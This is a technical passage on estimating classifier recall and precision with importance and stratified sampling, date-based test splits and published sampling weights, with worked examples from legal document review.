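In active testing, the evaluator uses the labels collected so far to decide which cases to label next. Marchant and Rubinstein do this with importance sampling, which gives each case its own probability of selection. In a collection of 100,000 documents, a uniform draw picks each one with probability 1 in 100,000. If the method instead picks a promising document with probability 1 in 10,000, that document gets a weight of 0.1. Estimated recall is the total weight of the relevant documents that the software flagged, divided by the total weight of all relevant documents in the sample. After each batch, the method updates the probabilities and stores the weights with the labels, so earlier labels remain usable.

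*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar method for document review called AutoStop. It samples high-ranking documents more often and uses the sampling weights to estimate how many relevant documents exist. The review stops when the number found is a large enough share of that estimate. A more cautious version uses the upper limit of the estimate.

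A relevant document can dominate the result if the method scored it as very unlikely to matter. If its chance of selection was a hundredth of the uniform chance, it is weighted as 100 documents. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) therefore mixes in a small amount of uniform sampling. If one draw in ten is uniform, no weight in Marchant and Rubinstein's method can exceed 10.

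Results for language models are mixed. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used a smaller model to choose test cases and got accurate estimates from few labels on four text-classification problems. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to written answers, but it did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The smaller model was often confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one, so those questions were rarely selected and had very large weights when they were. Grouping the questions by the smaller model's uncertainty and sampling at random within each group saved 22.9% of the labels on average. These studies estimated average error, so the savings may differ for recall on a rare class.

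*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratified and importance sampling by giving cases within each stratum unequal probabilities of selection. On handwritten digits from MNIST, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as useful as about 900 chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the classifier was wrong 19% of the time: 750 labels were as useful as about 1,200 random ones. On a small breast cancer data set, importance sampling alone was slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination was better. On another set of digits, importance sampling alone did best.

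### Splitting by date

As with malware, a test set meant to estimate future performance should come from a later period than the training data. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro collect a new batch of cases at regular intervals. An evaluator can stratify each period separately and give its strata their own weights.

Suppose the firm labels 500 e-mails from each of two months. The client sent 20,000 e-mails in March, 2% of them privileged, and 5,000 in April, 8% of them privileged. About 50 of the 1,000 labelled e-mails are privileged, or 5%. Weighting each March e-mail by 40 and each April e-mail by 10 gives the correct prevalence of 3.2%.

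If recent periods contain very few rare cases, the firm can sample more heavily from high-scoring e-mails within those periods or combine several months. It shouldn't fill the gap with privileged e-mails from before the cut-off date, because the software may have been trained on them. If a thread continues past the cut-off date, its later messages may quote earlier ones from the training data, so the firm should exclude that thread from the test set and report the exclusion.

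### Publishing the weights

If a published dataset contains only cases and labels, other people can't recover the real proportions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in agent skills, shows how much this can matter. Skills with bundled scripts make up 11.5% of the population but 40% of the study's sample, so the researchers gave each one a weight of 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and each skill without scripts a weight of 0.885/0.60, or 1.48. They also adjusted for the two sources of the skills. These adjustments lowered the estimated share of skills with flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automatic detector found in the full collection.

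For each case, the publisher should include:

- the label and the date
- the stratum, with its size and the number of cases sampled from it
- the probability of selection, if it varied within the stratum
- the thread or other group that the case belongs to.

Another firm can use the weights to calculate scores for its own class proportions. In the example with 100,000 documents, the weighted prevalence is 1.69%. A firm that expects 5% of its documents to be relevant multiplies the weights of relevant documents by 5/1.69 and those of all others by 95/98.31. Recall stays at 71% and precision rises from 60% to 82%, provided that the firm's documents in each class are similar to those in the example. With only the unweighted error rates, the firm would calculate a precision of 24%.

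The weights also work for classifiers that didn't exist when the lawyers drew the sample, because each weight depends only on how the document was selected. Suppose a new classifier finds all 300 relevant documents from the flagged stratum and two of the five from the unflagged one. Its estimated recall is (1,200 + 196)/1,690, or 83%. But each of those five documents changes estimated recall by about six points, so finding just one more could look like a large improvement. With the stratum sizes and sample counts, readers can calculate how much of that improvement may be due to chance.
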